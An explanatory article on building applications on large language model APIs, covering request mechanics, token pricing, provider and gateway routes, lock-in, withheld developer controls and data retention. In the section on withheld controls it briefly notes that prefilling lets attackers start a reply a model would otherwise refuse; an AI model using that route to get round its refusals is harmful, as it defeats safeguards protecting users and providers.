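# Large language model APIs: building applications on them and governing their use

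## What a model API is and how it entered everyday software

An application programming interface (API) is an agreed way for one program to request a service from another. A weather app on a phone, for example, sends a location to a forecasting company's computers in a format the company has published, and gets temperatures back. A model API works the same way, except that the service is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text so that it can produce more. Any program with an account and an internet connection can send text to the model and use the response, which can be an answer, a summary, a translation or computer code.

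A model provider is a company that trains a model and offers access to it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer is a person or firm that builds an application on a model it does not run or own, normally without ever holding a copy of it. A grocery company can therefore put a chatbot into its app without training a model, but the chatbot can stop working for an afternoon if a data centre on another continent has trouble.

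### One request, there and back

Suppose a shopper types a question about fish tacos into such a grocery app. The app passes the question to the developer's server, which builds a request to the provider. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI opened the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot to developers. The launch post, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, contains a seven-line sample request. Today's services still use most of the parts of that request.

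The request begins with an address on the provider's servers and a key, a long secret string that identifies the developer's account. The provider uses the key to decide whether to answer, whom to bill and whom to cut off, so a careful developer keeps it on a server and out of the app, where anyone could copy it. The request then names a model, in this case gpt-3.5-turbo, and ends with a list of messages, each labeled by origin. "User" marks what the end user typed, and "assistant" marks the model's earlier replies. "System" marks the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer sends with each request and that the end user normally does not see. The grocery company's system prompt might tell the model to stick to food and suggest things the shop stocks.

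The provider's software checks the key and splits the messages into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words. The list of messages is partly a convenience for programmers, because, as OpenAI explained, the servers still turn it into a plain sequence of tokens before the model processes it. The developer's instructions and the shopper's question therefore reach the model as one text with markers in between. The model computes a next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The servers convert the tokens back into words and return them with a count of input and output tokens, which determines the bill. The developer's server can then check the reply, match the ingredients to products, or pass it on unchanged, and the shopper sees an answer with the grocery company's branding.

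The provider sees the text of the request and the account that sent it, but isn't told what the application is for or who is using it unless the developer includes that information in the request.

A model name can also refer to different versions over time. When it launched, gpt-3.5-turbo was an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version, and OpenAI told developers that it would do so in April 2023. Developers who wanted the model to stay the same could instead name a snapshot, which is one fixed version. OpenAI committed to supporting the first snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, until at least 1 June, three months after the launch.

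The basic interface keeps no memory. Once the reply has gone out, the next request starts from nothing, and if the shopper follows up with "and without dairy?", those three words on their own mean very little. So the application stores the conversation and resends all of it at every turn. Say the system prompt runs to 200 tokens, each question to 50 and each reply to 150. The first turn takes 400 tokens, 250 in and 150 out. By the tenth turn the application is sending the system prompt, ten questions and nine replies, 2,050 tokens in all, to get another 150 back. Over the ten turns the provider processes 13,000 tokens, although the system prompt and the whole conversation contain only 2,200 tokens of distinct text. In general, with a system prompt of *s* tokens, questions of *q* and replies of *r*, a conversation of *n* turns needs

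*ns* + *qn*(*n* + 1)/2 + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input, so the input for a long chat grows roughly with the square of its length.

Providers have since added ways to reduce this burden. OpenAI now has developer guides on managing "conversation state" and on "compaction", a technique for handling long-running conversations that can optionally run on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a separate rate for cached input, which is text the servers have processed recently and don't need to process again. Letting the provider store the conversation saves the developer some work, but the provider then holds that data.

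### From manual review to open sign-up

OpenAI had been selling access to models for almost three years before the ChatGPT launch. GPT-3, an earlier model, became available through the API in 2020, according to VentureBeat. It continued whatever text it was given, and developers steered it by putting a few examples of what they wanted at the top. Nine months in, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on the service and more than 300 applications were using the model. Much of that wide gap must be people trying things out, but some of it may reflect how hard it was to get an application approved.

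Developers had to get off a waiting list, and OpenAI then reviewed each finished application before it went live. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries but kept the review. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) linked the move to new safety features, including a free filter to help developers detect abuse. OpenAI's announcement (2021) also listed nine categories of content that developers must not knowingly generate, including hate, harassment, political campaigning and malware. Sexual content was on the list because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and the company expected to allow some uses as its filters improved. Over the next few years, OpenAI gave up more manual checks as its automatic ones improved.

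ChatGPT launched as a website in November 2022, and The Decoder (2023) reported that the website was the only way to use it until March 2023. OpenAI then offered the chatbot's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, through its API at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI attributed the lower price to engineering work that had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December, and said early testers had switched from the older text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

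The ten-turn conversation above would have cost 2.6 cents at the new price and 26 cents at the old one. A company would struggle to give away a feature that costs 26 cents per long chat, but it could treat 2.6 cents as a marketing expense. Customers with very heavy traffic could also reserve their own computing capacity instead of using shared servers, which OpenAI estimated might make sense above roughly 450 million tokens a day. At the standard price, that much traffic costs $900 a day, or $81,000 over 90 days. This is close to the $78,000 for three months that Gizmodo (2023) reported from leaked OpenAI product briefs.

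### The other changes of 1 March 2023

The launch post also listed changes that OpenAI had made after six months of feedback from API customers. These changes have arguably mattered more than the price to anyone who wants to oversee these services.

OpenAI stopped using data from the API to train its models unless the customer opted in. Previously the burden ran the other way: Gizmodo quoted terms under which data from before 1 March may have gone into improving the service if the customer had not opted out. The choice of default matters because much of this text comes from end users, who have no API account and no setting to change. (The terms on data have become a good deal more intricate since.)

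OpenAI also introduced a default retention period of 30 days, with stricter options for some customers. It kept the data to identify abuse, and Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's staff and contractors had access during that time. A retention period therefore determines both how far back a provider can look for misuse and how long its staff and contractors can read an end user's private messages.

OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch, a change it credited to better automated monitoring. That monitoring, along with later checks on accounts, replaced the review. The change matters because the review had someone outside the developer's company examine an application's purpose before the public could use it, while monitoring starts only once the application is sending traffic.

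OpenAI also simplified its terms of service, which now gave users ownership of both the input and the output. A firm that owns what the model writes can publish and sell it, but probably has a weaker case for calling it someone else's product if it causes harm.

The last item was an apology from OpenAI, whose service had been down more than it or its customers expected for two months. The company made stability its engineers' first priority and wrote "Please hold us accountable", but it named no specific target. For governance, this is the first public sign of a new kind of dependence, because developers cannot repair a provider's outage. Given these outages, *Winners and losers in the race to add AI*, published in the newsletter Platformer the same week, seems optimistic in suggesting that paying for ChatGPT inside another company's app guaranteed access to a service whose own website often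 went offline.

### The first products

The announcement featured five companies. One, the language-learning app Speak, used Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI added to its API on the same day. The other four built on the ChatGPT model in different ways.

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had the simplest product, a friendly chatbot called My AI that could recommend things or write a haiku. Snap first offered it as an experiment to subscribers of its $4-a-month premium tier. The 750 million monthly users that OpenAI cited were the audience of the whole Snapchat app, not just those subscribers. My AI later drew the attention of regulators in Britain and the United States.

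Quizlet, a study app with more than 60 million students, had worked with OpenAI for three years and had already used GPT-3 for vocabulary exercises and practice tests. In an interview for *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (Kahn, 2023), Quizlet's chief executive, Lex Bayer, described its new tutor, Q-Chat, as a chatbot that uses the Socratic method on top of the company's own library of study material. Bayer knew that ChatGPT was prone to inventing information, so Quizlet restricted the tutor to the question-and-answer sets that users had uploaded and to closely related material. He claimed only that this reduced the chance of the bot straying.

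Instacart, a grocery delivery company, planned to release a feature later that year that would answer questions like the one about fish tacos and put the ingredients in the customer's basket. The feature combined ChatGPT with Instacart's own AI and product data from more than 75,000 shops. Shopify used the model in Shop, its consumer app with 100 million shoppers, to power a shopping assistant that made recommendations in response to customers' requests.

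Platformer criticized this first wave of products, which also included a $10-a-month set of writing tools in the note-taking app Notion. It called them "essentially just white-labeled versions of ChatGPT" and said they were betting that people wouldn't copy and paste from OpenAI's website, where nearly all of it was free. That seems a fair description of My AI, but it fits Quizlet and Instacart less well, because their products depended on data that ChatGPT did not have, and Instacart's feature was meant to end in a purchase. All four products did share a supplier, and a student using Q-Chat and a teenager using My AI were using the same model under unrelated brand names.

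### Growth, by the providers' own count

The usage figures that follow come from the companies that sell the service. In March 2021 OpenAI was generating 4.5 billion words a day, which is about 6 billion tokens a day, or roughly 4 million a minute. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled on stage the figures from OpenAI's first developer conference in 2023, but two records of his remarks differ on the number of tokens. A transcript by the note-taking service Coconote gives about 300 million a minute, while Willison (2025), who was typing in the audience, recorded 200 million in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. The transcript preserves the whole sentence, which counts in its favour, but it also turns 800 million weekly ChatGPT users into "800 people", so some doubt remains. Both records give 2 million developers a week in 2023.

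OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute and 4 million developers for October 2025. By 31 March 2026, less than six months later, it reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute, over two and a half times as many (OpenAI, 2026). Google's volume is at least in the same range. Alphabet reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API for October 2026, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026).

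So OpenAI's traffic grew twentyfold or thirtyfold between 2023 and 2025, depending on whose notes are right. By the end of that stretch the API was handling in a minute about as many tokens as it had generated in a whole day in early 2021. (The comparison is a loose one, because the early figure covers only what the model wrote and the later ones seem to cover everything it processed.)

The developer counts are much weaker evidence of growth. The 2 million figure covers developers active in a week, while the 4 million figure covers those who "have built with OpenAI", apparently at any time. The number of weekly developers may therefore have doubled over those two years or hardly grown.

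Token counts are also an imperfect measure of adoption because they can rise without any new users. An application uses more tokens when it resends a long conversation, starts feeding in whole documents, or leaves a model working alone for an hour. OpenAI's announcements do not explain what its count includes, and Google may count differently, so the figures do not establish that Google's API is twice as widely used. The growth is too large for these factors to explain entirely, but a twentyfold increase in tokens does not mean that the number of users grew as much. The 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) are the audience OpenAI offers to developers who launch their products inside ChatGPT. That figure does not measure API use, which puts the model inside the developer's product.

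### Who stands between the model and the person using it

A single reply can involve several organisations. Suppose a school buys a tutoring app. The model provider trained the model and sells access to it, and the developer wrote the app. The school is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished application in its own work. The pupil is the end user and may not know which model is answering. In Snapchat's case, the developer and the deployer are the same firm. The application may also affect people who never use it, such as a parent who receives a report it drafted about the pupil.

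Developers can also reach a model through a company other than its maker. OpenAI's API ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models to its own Azure customers. Kahn observed that this seemed to make the two partners competitors. Jason Wong, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, thought Microsoft would do well either way, because it was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits from customers who went to OpenAI directly. Some developers add a gateway, a service that passes requests to one of several models or providers.

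Each party sees only part of the system. The provider has the text of the requests but often knows little about the setting. The developer knows the application well but can only observe the model from outside. The deployer knows the pupils but may never have seen the system prompt. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others with some justification. Even before the launch, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had warned companies that "you can't just blame a third-party developer of the technology", as quoted by Gizmodo. (The "third-party developer" here is whoever made the AI, so the provider in the case of an API.) Atleson also ruled out the excuse that the technology is a black box. But this was a blog post by one of the agency's lawyers, and it left open how to divide the blame.

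### When a service becomes infrastructure

People in the industry began describing language models as infrastructure early on. Notion's chief executive, Ivan Zhao, told Platformer that the language model was like electricity and that Notion's writing tools were the first light bulb. Platformer hoped the market would develop like cloud computing, with a handful of companies providing the base and many start-ups thriving on top, but worried that the base might give way beneath them. By 2026 OpenAI was describing itself as "becoming the core infrastructure for AI", though it did so while announcing that it had raised $122 billion, when it had good reason to present itself as indispensable.

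The label matters because societies tend to expect more of a power grid than of a popular app: steady supply, fair access, and some public say in how the owners run it. A test that does not depend on anyone's marketing is therefore useful. Four criteria cover most of what people mean by the word.

- Many different uses rest on it. Electricity runs both hospitals and toasters, and its supplier need not know which.
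- Users rarely notice it. They think about the toaster, and about the grid only during a power cut.
- It is costly to replace, in money, in time or in lost quality. Lock-in is the name for such costs when they keep a customer with its present provider.
- Its failures spread, so that one fault stops many things that have no visible connection with each other.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and a product can meet some but not others. A leading spreadsheet program serves many purposes and is hard to give up, but its users know they are using it, and a crash on one computer does not stop work on others. Settling each criterion for model APIs would require different evidence. Token counts are weak evidence, mainly for the first criterion, because a few kinds of use could produce a huge volume of traffic.

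The policy debate about model APIs centers on three questions. The first is who is accountable, and to whom, when an application built on another company's model causes harm. The second is what safeguards are needed for links from a model to other software, such as mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and for the application's dependence on a live connection to the provider. The third is how much control a few model providers should have over other firms' products through the providers' prices, rules and power to refuse service.

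## Choosing a route to a model and estimating the cost

A developer can often reach the same model through several companies, and the choice of company does much to determine who will control the finished application. For example, a recruitment site might want an assistant that answers candidates' questions, such as whether a job allows remote work or how long a decision usually takes. Later it might add a feature that ranks the applicants for each vacancy, so that an employer with 300 applications knows which to read first. The site is the developer, an employer who uses the ranking is a deployer, and the candidates are the end users of the assistant. Candidates don't use the ranking, but it affects them far more than the assistant does.

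The site has five routes to choose from.

| Route | Who can read the text | Who decides how long a version stays | Who sets the price | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Cloud company's resale | Cloud company, and for some models the provider | Provider and cloud company | Whichever of the two runs the service | Either |
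| Gateway | Gateway and the company running the model | The company running the model | The same company, plus a gateway fee | Gateway, host or provider |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | Host | Host, but the customer can take the same version elsewhere | Host | Host |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Developer | Developer | Sellers of hardware and power | Developer, within the licence |

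### Buying from the provider or from a cloud company

The direct route takes the least work and gives access to everything the provider sells, but the provider holds all four powers in the table. The site can keep the model fixed by naming a snapshot, but only while the provider offers that snapshot. If the site uses an alias instead, the model may change every few weeks. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four updates to the alias chat-latest between early May and early August 2026, though OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. Customers can also lose access altogether, as those of Claude Fable 5 did for a time before Anthropic restored it, according to the notices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The direct route suits a small team that wants to find out whether candidates will use an assistant at all, because the team has little to lose if the terms change.

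Cloud companies resell many of the same models under two arrangements. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Amazon operates the service, sets the price and sends the bill. Anthropic's *Pricing* explains that Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product, which Anthropic operates at its own rates. AWS only passes on the bill, which has a single line. The two are easy to confuse because a customer of either might say that it "uses Claude through Amazon".

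Privacy was a large part of Bedrock's appeal. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that it does not, and that the models run in accounts their makers cannot enter. But for access to certain models, AWS now requires a setting that lets it keep customers' prompts and outputs and share them with the model's provider. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that AWS "broke that deal" with the regulated and European organisations that had chosen Bedrock for its privacy. That criticism is fair for customers who came for the affected models, but too harsh for those who don't need them, because they can still choose zero retention.

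AWS's *Data retention* describes the setting as applying to one region at a time. If a site forbids retention in Frankfurt and later adds servers in Ireland, each model's default applies in Ireland until someone changes the setting there. Still, the cloud route makes sense if the site already keeps its applicants' CVs with AWS and its largest employers have approved AWS as a supplier but don't know Anthropic.

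### Going through a gateway

A gateway gives the site one account and one request format for many models. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, offers more than 400 models from over 70 providers and adds a fee of about 5 to 5.5% to their prices, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*.

A customer who uses a gateway depends on both the gateway and the model's provider. Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), customers get models only on an "as-available" basis, each model's provider keeps sole control over access to it, and either company can suspend a customer that breaks the provider's terms, with or without notice. Customers must check for themselves whether each provider stores their data or trains on it. OpenRouter doesn't store prompts by default, apart from a few safety exceptions, but it records each request's size and timing. It offers a 1%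 discount to customers who let it use their text.

Unless the developer intervenes, a gateway may send successive requests to different hosts, and some gateways also substitute models. Nous Research, which makes an agent program that works with OpenRouter, documents settings that restrict requests to named hosts, exclude particular hosts, or sort hosts by price or speed. A gateway is a good choice while the site is comparing a dozen models on sample questions that contain no personal details. It is harder to justify for the ranking, because the site should be able to say which company processed an application.

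### Using an open-weight model

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so several companies can sell access to the same one. Eleven days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering it on OpenRouter, most at the same input price as Moonshot. When another company hosts the model, users' messages go to that company and the model's maker never sees them. The maker can still set conditions for hosts through the model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its corporate group's revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months.

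A host can still drop a model. Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6* gives 30 October 2026 as that model's retirement date, and Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* gives the end of December as the planned date for retiring the whole K2 series from Moonshot's own service. The weights remain public, so a customer that depends on K2.6 can look for another host or run the model itself. A customer of a closed model has neither option when the provider retires it. This route fits a site that wants a Chinese model for its price but won't send applicants' data to China.

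A site that runs the model on its own machines has full control over all four matters but must spend heavily on equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists most of them as stored in 4 bits each, so the parameters alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The model uses only a small share of them for any one token, but the machines still have to keep them all in memory.

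The site's traffic wouldn't justify that. As calculated below, the assistant would process about 41 million tokens a day, far below the 450 million at which OpenAI thought in 2023 that even reserved capacity might start to save money. That figure was for a much older model, so it is a rough guide. A smaller open-weight model would need far less equipment. The stronger reason to own the machines is usually confidentiality, as in a hospital whose patient records may not leave the building, or a need to keep one model version unchanged for years.

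### What the assistant costs

Suppose the assistant has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, a candidate's question averages 100 and a reply 200, and a typical conversation has six turns. With the resending, the input grows from 1,100 tokens in the first turn to 2,600 in the sixth:

1,100 + 1,400 + 1,700 + 2,000 + 2,300 + 2,600 = 11,100 tokens

The six replies add 1,200 tokens of output. At 100,000 conversations a month, the site pays for 1.11 billion tokens of input and 120 million of output. At the March 2023 price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, which was the same for input and output, that comes to $2,460 a month.

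Today's prices fall on both sides of that figure. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists $0.66 and $1.98 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, doubling during the seven peak hours each weekday.

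Caching lowers these bills. The provider already processed 8,500 of the 11,100 input tokens a turn earlier, and the other 2,600 are new. For the old text, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2 instead of $8. Anthropic and OpenAI normally charge 1.25 times the input price the first time a piece of text goes into the cache. DeepSeek lists no such surcharge.

| Model | Monthly bill, no caching | Monthly bill, with caching |
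|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | $2,460 | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $13,680 | $7,570 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $171 | $101 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $970 | $428 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1,940 | $856 |

With caching, a conversation on Fable 5.2 costs 7.57 cents, which is the sum of 8,500 tokens at $0.20 per million, 2,600 at $10 and 1,200 output tokens at $40. Output accounts for 4.8 cents of that, so once caching is on, the site would save more by getting the assistant to give shorter answers than by trimming its system prompt.

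These savings assume that candidates reply within five minutes, which is how long Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts. A candidate who stops to check a work permit may take longer. If every pause outlasted the cache, the site would pay the surcharge on all 11,100 tokens without saving anything, and its monthly bill would be $15,900, more than with no caching. A one-hour cache costs twice the input price to fill and would bring the monthly bill to $9,130. Prompts can also be too short to cache. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a minimum of 4,096 tokens, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), so none of the assistant's requests would have qualified. The minimum for its successor, Opus 5, is 512.

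The choice of model affects the cost far more than any of this. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Luna, while caching cuts the bill for either by slightly less than half. A sensible developer would first test whether Luna answers candidates' questions well enough, and pay for a larger model only where it doesn't.

List prices also leave out some of the bill. Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). If the site had counted its tokens with another company's model, the uncached Fable bill would be nearer $17,800 than $13,680. Many models also generate private reasoning before they answer, which providers charge for as output. On Fable 5.2, 500 such tokens per reply would add $12,000 a month. Solvimon also cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Kimi K3's longer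 reasoning made comparable tasks 50 to 70% more expensive than on GPT-5.6, despite similar list prices. Solvimon sells billing software, so it has an interest in making bills look complicated. The cost of a finished task is therefore a better basis for a budget than the cost per token.

None of these figures will last. Solvimon counted 20 price events at OpenAI in twelve months and 14 at Anthropic, many of them cuts. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after launch. It attributed the cut to efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Prices also rise. DeepSeek once charged $0.435 and $0.87 for V4 Pro, and at those rates the assistant would have cost $587 a month without caching. DeepSeek (2026) announced the present, higher rates in August 2026, three days before they took effect.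 Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double on 1 December.

An open-weight model offers some protection against such increases because the customer can switch to another host, though it may not be cheaper. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a real-time price equal to DeepSeek's peak rate. Doubleword charges half that for work that can wait up to 24 hours, which would suit the ranking but not a live chat with a candidate.

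The ranking would be the cheaper feature. Suppose the site receives 50,000 applications a month, each with 3,000 tokens of CV, job description and instructions, and wants a 200-token assessment of each. Fable 5.2 would cost $1,600 a month, or $800 at Anthropic's half-price rate for delayed processing. Luna would cost $20. Cost would therefore not stop the site from automating the decision that matters most to the candidates.

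### How lock-in begins

In principle, the site could switch to DeepSeek by changing an address, a key and a model name, because DeepSeek accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. In January 2026 OpenAI announced Open Responses, an open specification based on its own format and meant to let one application work with many providers.

But a compatible format guarantees only that the new provider's software can read the request. Suppose the site has spent two months adjusting its system prompt until the assistant stopped telling candidates that they were likely to get an interview. A new model behaves differently from the one the prompt was adjusted for, so the site has to repeat the adjustments and the testing.

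Tool calling, in which the model outputs a request for the application to run a function such as looking up a vacancy, also ties the application to its provider. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post by the company Mozilla.ai, argues that the large labs train their models heavily on their own tools and working environments, so the models often do worse in generic ones. A developer gets the best results by building on the provider's tools, but another provider's model won't have been trained on them.

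The post's main concern is state, meaning everything a model carries over from one step to the next. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, so that the application sends only a reference to the previous reply, or the application can store everything itself and resend it. Even then, the model's private reasoning arrives encrypted. The developer can keep it and return it to OpenAI, but cannot read it or translate it for another company's model. The same is true of the shortened version of a long conversation that OpenAI's compaction produces. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning. Some providers offer memory that lasts across conversations, but the post warns that developers can't easily search, correct or export its contents.

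Mozilla.ai sells a control layer that keeps this state under the developer's control, but it acknowledges in the post that the provider's version has benefits. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar games, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings: it let the model keep its reasoning between turns and turned on compaction. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. Developers who refuse such features on principle may build a worse product and pay more to run it.

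This is strong evidence that long tasks go better when a model keeps its reasoning, but weaker evidence that the provider has to hide that reasoning from developers. The comparison was between keeping the reasoning and dropping it, and a developer who had it in plain text might get much of the same gain. The provider's separate decision to hide the reasoning creates the lock-in.

How much this matters depends on the application. The site can store a candidate's six-turn chat as plain text in its own database and lose almost nothing. An agent that has worked on a software project for three days would lose much more in a move.

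Depending on a provider's tools is risky even for a customer who never plans to switch providers, because the provider may withdraw them. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its stored prompts, its Evals testing platform and its Agent Builder. It has also closed fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, to new users. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models they were trained from. A customer who keeps prompts and test questions in their own files has less to rebuild when a tool is withdrawn.

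### Controls that providers withhold

A language model can do more than its provider's API allows. An article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum describes four controls that developers have when they run an open-weight model on their own machines but mostly lack with a closed model.

Token probabilities are the most relevant to the ranking. At each step the model computes how likely each possible next token is, then picks one. If the site asks for "invite" or "decline", knowing whether the model favoured "decline" by 99 to 1 or by 51 to 49 would let a person review the close cases. According to the article, Google returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. The site can instead ask the same question ten times and count the answers, at ten times the price. Even full access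 might not help much, since a model that has just reasoned its way to "decline" will give that word a probability close to 1. That is presumably why the article also calls for probabilities over the reasoning.

Developers also get only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the assistant wrongly tells a nurse that her foreign qualification doesn't count, the full reasoning might show whether the model misread her question or had the rule wrong, but a summary may leave that step out.

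Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. It can force an answer into a fixed form, or let the application keep the good beginning of a reply and regenerate the rest. Anthropic allowed it until its Claude 4.6 models. The last control, constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break a given pattern. Most providers offer it for JSON, a common data format, but it could enforce any format a developer can define, such as legal chess moves.

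Providers have reasons for these limits. Access to probabilities and full reasoning makes it easier to distill a model, which means training a cheaper rival on its output. Hiding the reasoning also allows it to stay uncensored, which some safety researchers value. Prefilling helps attackers, who can write the start of an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The article argues that providers could screen for such attacks with their existing filters and offer the extra controls in a separate API for advanced users. This argument seems weakest for distillation, because a filter can't undo copying that has already happened. It is much stronger for constrained decoding, which reveals little about the model. The best explanation the article finds for that limit is that most customers don't need the feature.

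These limits are mostly a nuisance for the assistant, but for the ranking they remove some of the most direct ways to find out how sure the model was and why. A developer may accept a somewhat weaker open-weight model to get them back. The developer would then have to choose the host carefully, because each host decides which controls to make available. DeepSeek's own service, for example, offers prefilling only as a beta feature.

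## What the provider sees, keeps and may use

Candidates tell a recruitment site a lot about themselves. Someone who asks the assistant whether a foreign work permit is acceptable may mention a nationality, a spouse's visa and a current employer in one message, and the ranking feature sends the model a whole CV with each request. Another company will process all of this unless the site runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

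### What leaves the application

Encryption protects each request in transit, but the provider's machines normally have to decrypt it before the model can use it. Other companies may be involved in decryption. Cloudflare, a network company, decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and European addresses on OpenAI's behalf, within the chosen region.

The application resends the conversation at every turn, so in a six-turn chat it sends a detail from the candidate's first message to the provider six times, and each request can leave a separate copy in a log.

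OpenAI stores two kinds of data: abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs help it find customers who break its usage policy. They can contain prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text breaks a rule. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, so how long OpenAI keeps it depends on the feature. Conversations and files that the site stores on OpenAI's servers stay there until the site deletes them.

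Some defaults are easy to miss. OpenAI's overview table lists application state retention for its Responses interface as "None, see below for exceptions". One of the exceptions is the default setting, under which OpenAI stores each response for at least 30 days unless the site turns this off.

The discounts that cut the site's bills also affect how long providers keep its data. Prompt caching can leave encrypted intermediate results on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's half-price delayed processing stores data for 29 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The site can't use this discount for its CVs if it wants zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies once it has answered.

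### How the terms compare

OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, and Anthropic trains on stored data only with the customer's express permission. Google's terms for its Gemini API, as they stood in late 2025, made a similar commitment to paying customers. On free accounts outside Europe, Google could use the text to improve its products and let human reviewers read it. A developer who uses a free account to test a prototype on real CVs, before anyone has approved a budget, could easily allow this without realising.

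| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Gemini API (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | No | No | Not on paid accounts |
| Usual retention | Abuse logs up to 30 days, some features until deletion | Up to 30 days, compulsory for the top models | Abuse logs for 55 days |
| Region of processing | US, Europe or United Arab Emirates, for eligible customers | Chosen by a setting in each request | Anywhere Google has facilities, with a choice of region through Google Cloud |
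| Zero retention | With approval | With approval, but top models need a special arrangement | With approval, through Google Cloud |
| Exceptions | Legal duties, suspected child-abuse images, severe risks | Legal duties, flagged content for up to 2 years | Legal duties, staff review of flagged prompts |

Anthropic's documents don't make clear how long it usually keeps API data. In the help article *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its current developer documentation, conversations are not retained by default, except with its top models, yet the setting that turns on 30-day retention is called "Standard data retention". A cautious site would plan for 30 days and ask Anthropic what applies to its account.

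Providers that promise not to train on data still run classifiers over the text. When a classifier flags a chat, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If a classifier flags a job candidate's question about bomb disposal work, the question could stay on file for up to two years under a contract she has never seen.

### The order that suspended deletion

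A court can order a provider to keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, worried that users who had got ChatGPT to reproduce articles would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the court rejected the objection.

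The order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement and users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It did not affect API customers with such an agreement, because OpenAI had no logs of their outputs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge formally lifted the order on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

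Suppose the recruitment site had told candidates in April 2025 that its supplier would delete their chats within 30 days. By July this would have been false, although neither company had changed its policy and the candidates had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI hadn't broken its terms, which allow longer retention when the law requires it. The site's mistake would have been to leave out that exception.

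The order also showed why zero retention is useful, since a provider can't preserve or hand over text it never stored. The court didn't order the provider to start recording, though a court perhaps could.

### Zero retention and the search for misuse

OpenAI offers approved customers two levels of protection. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs but still lets them use features that store data. Zero Data Retention does the same and also forces the storage setting off for ordinary requests. Customers on either level are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

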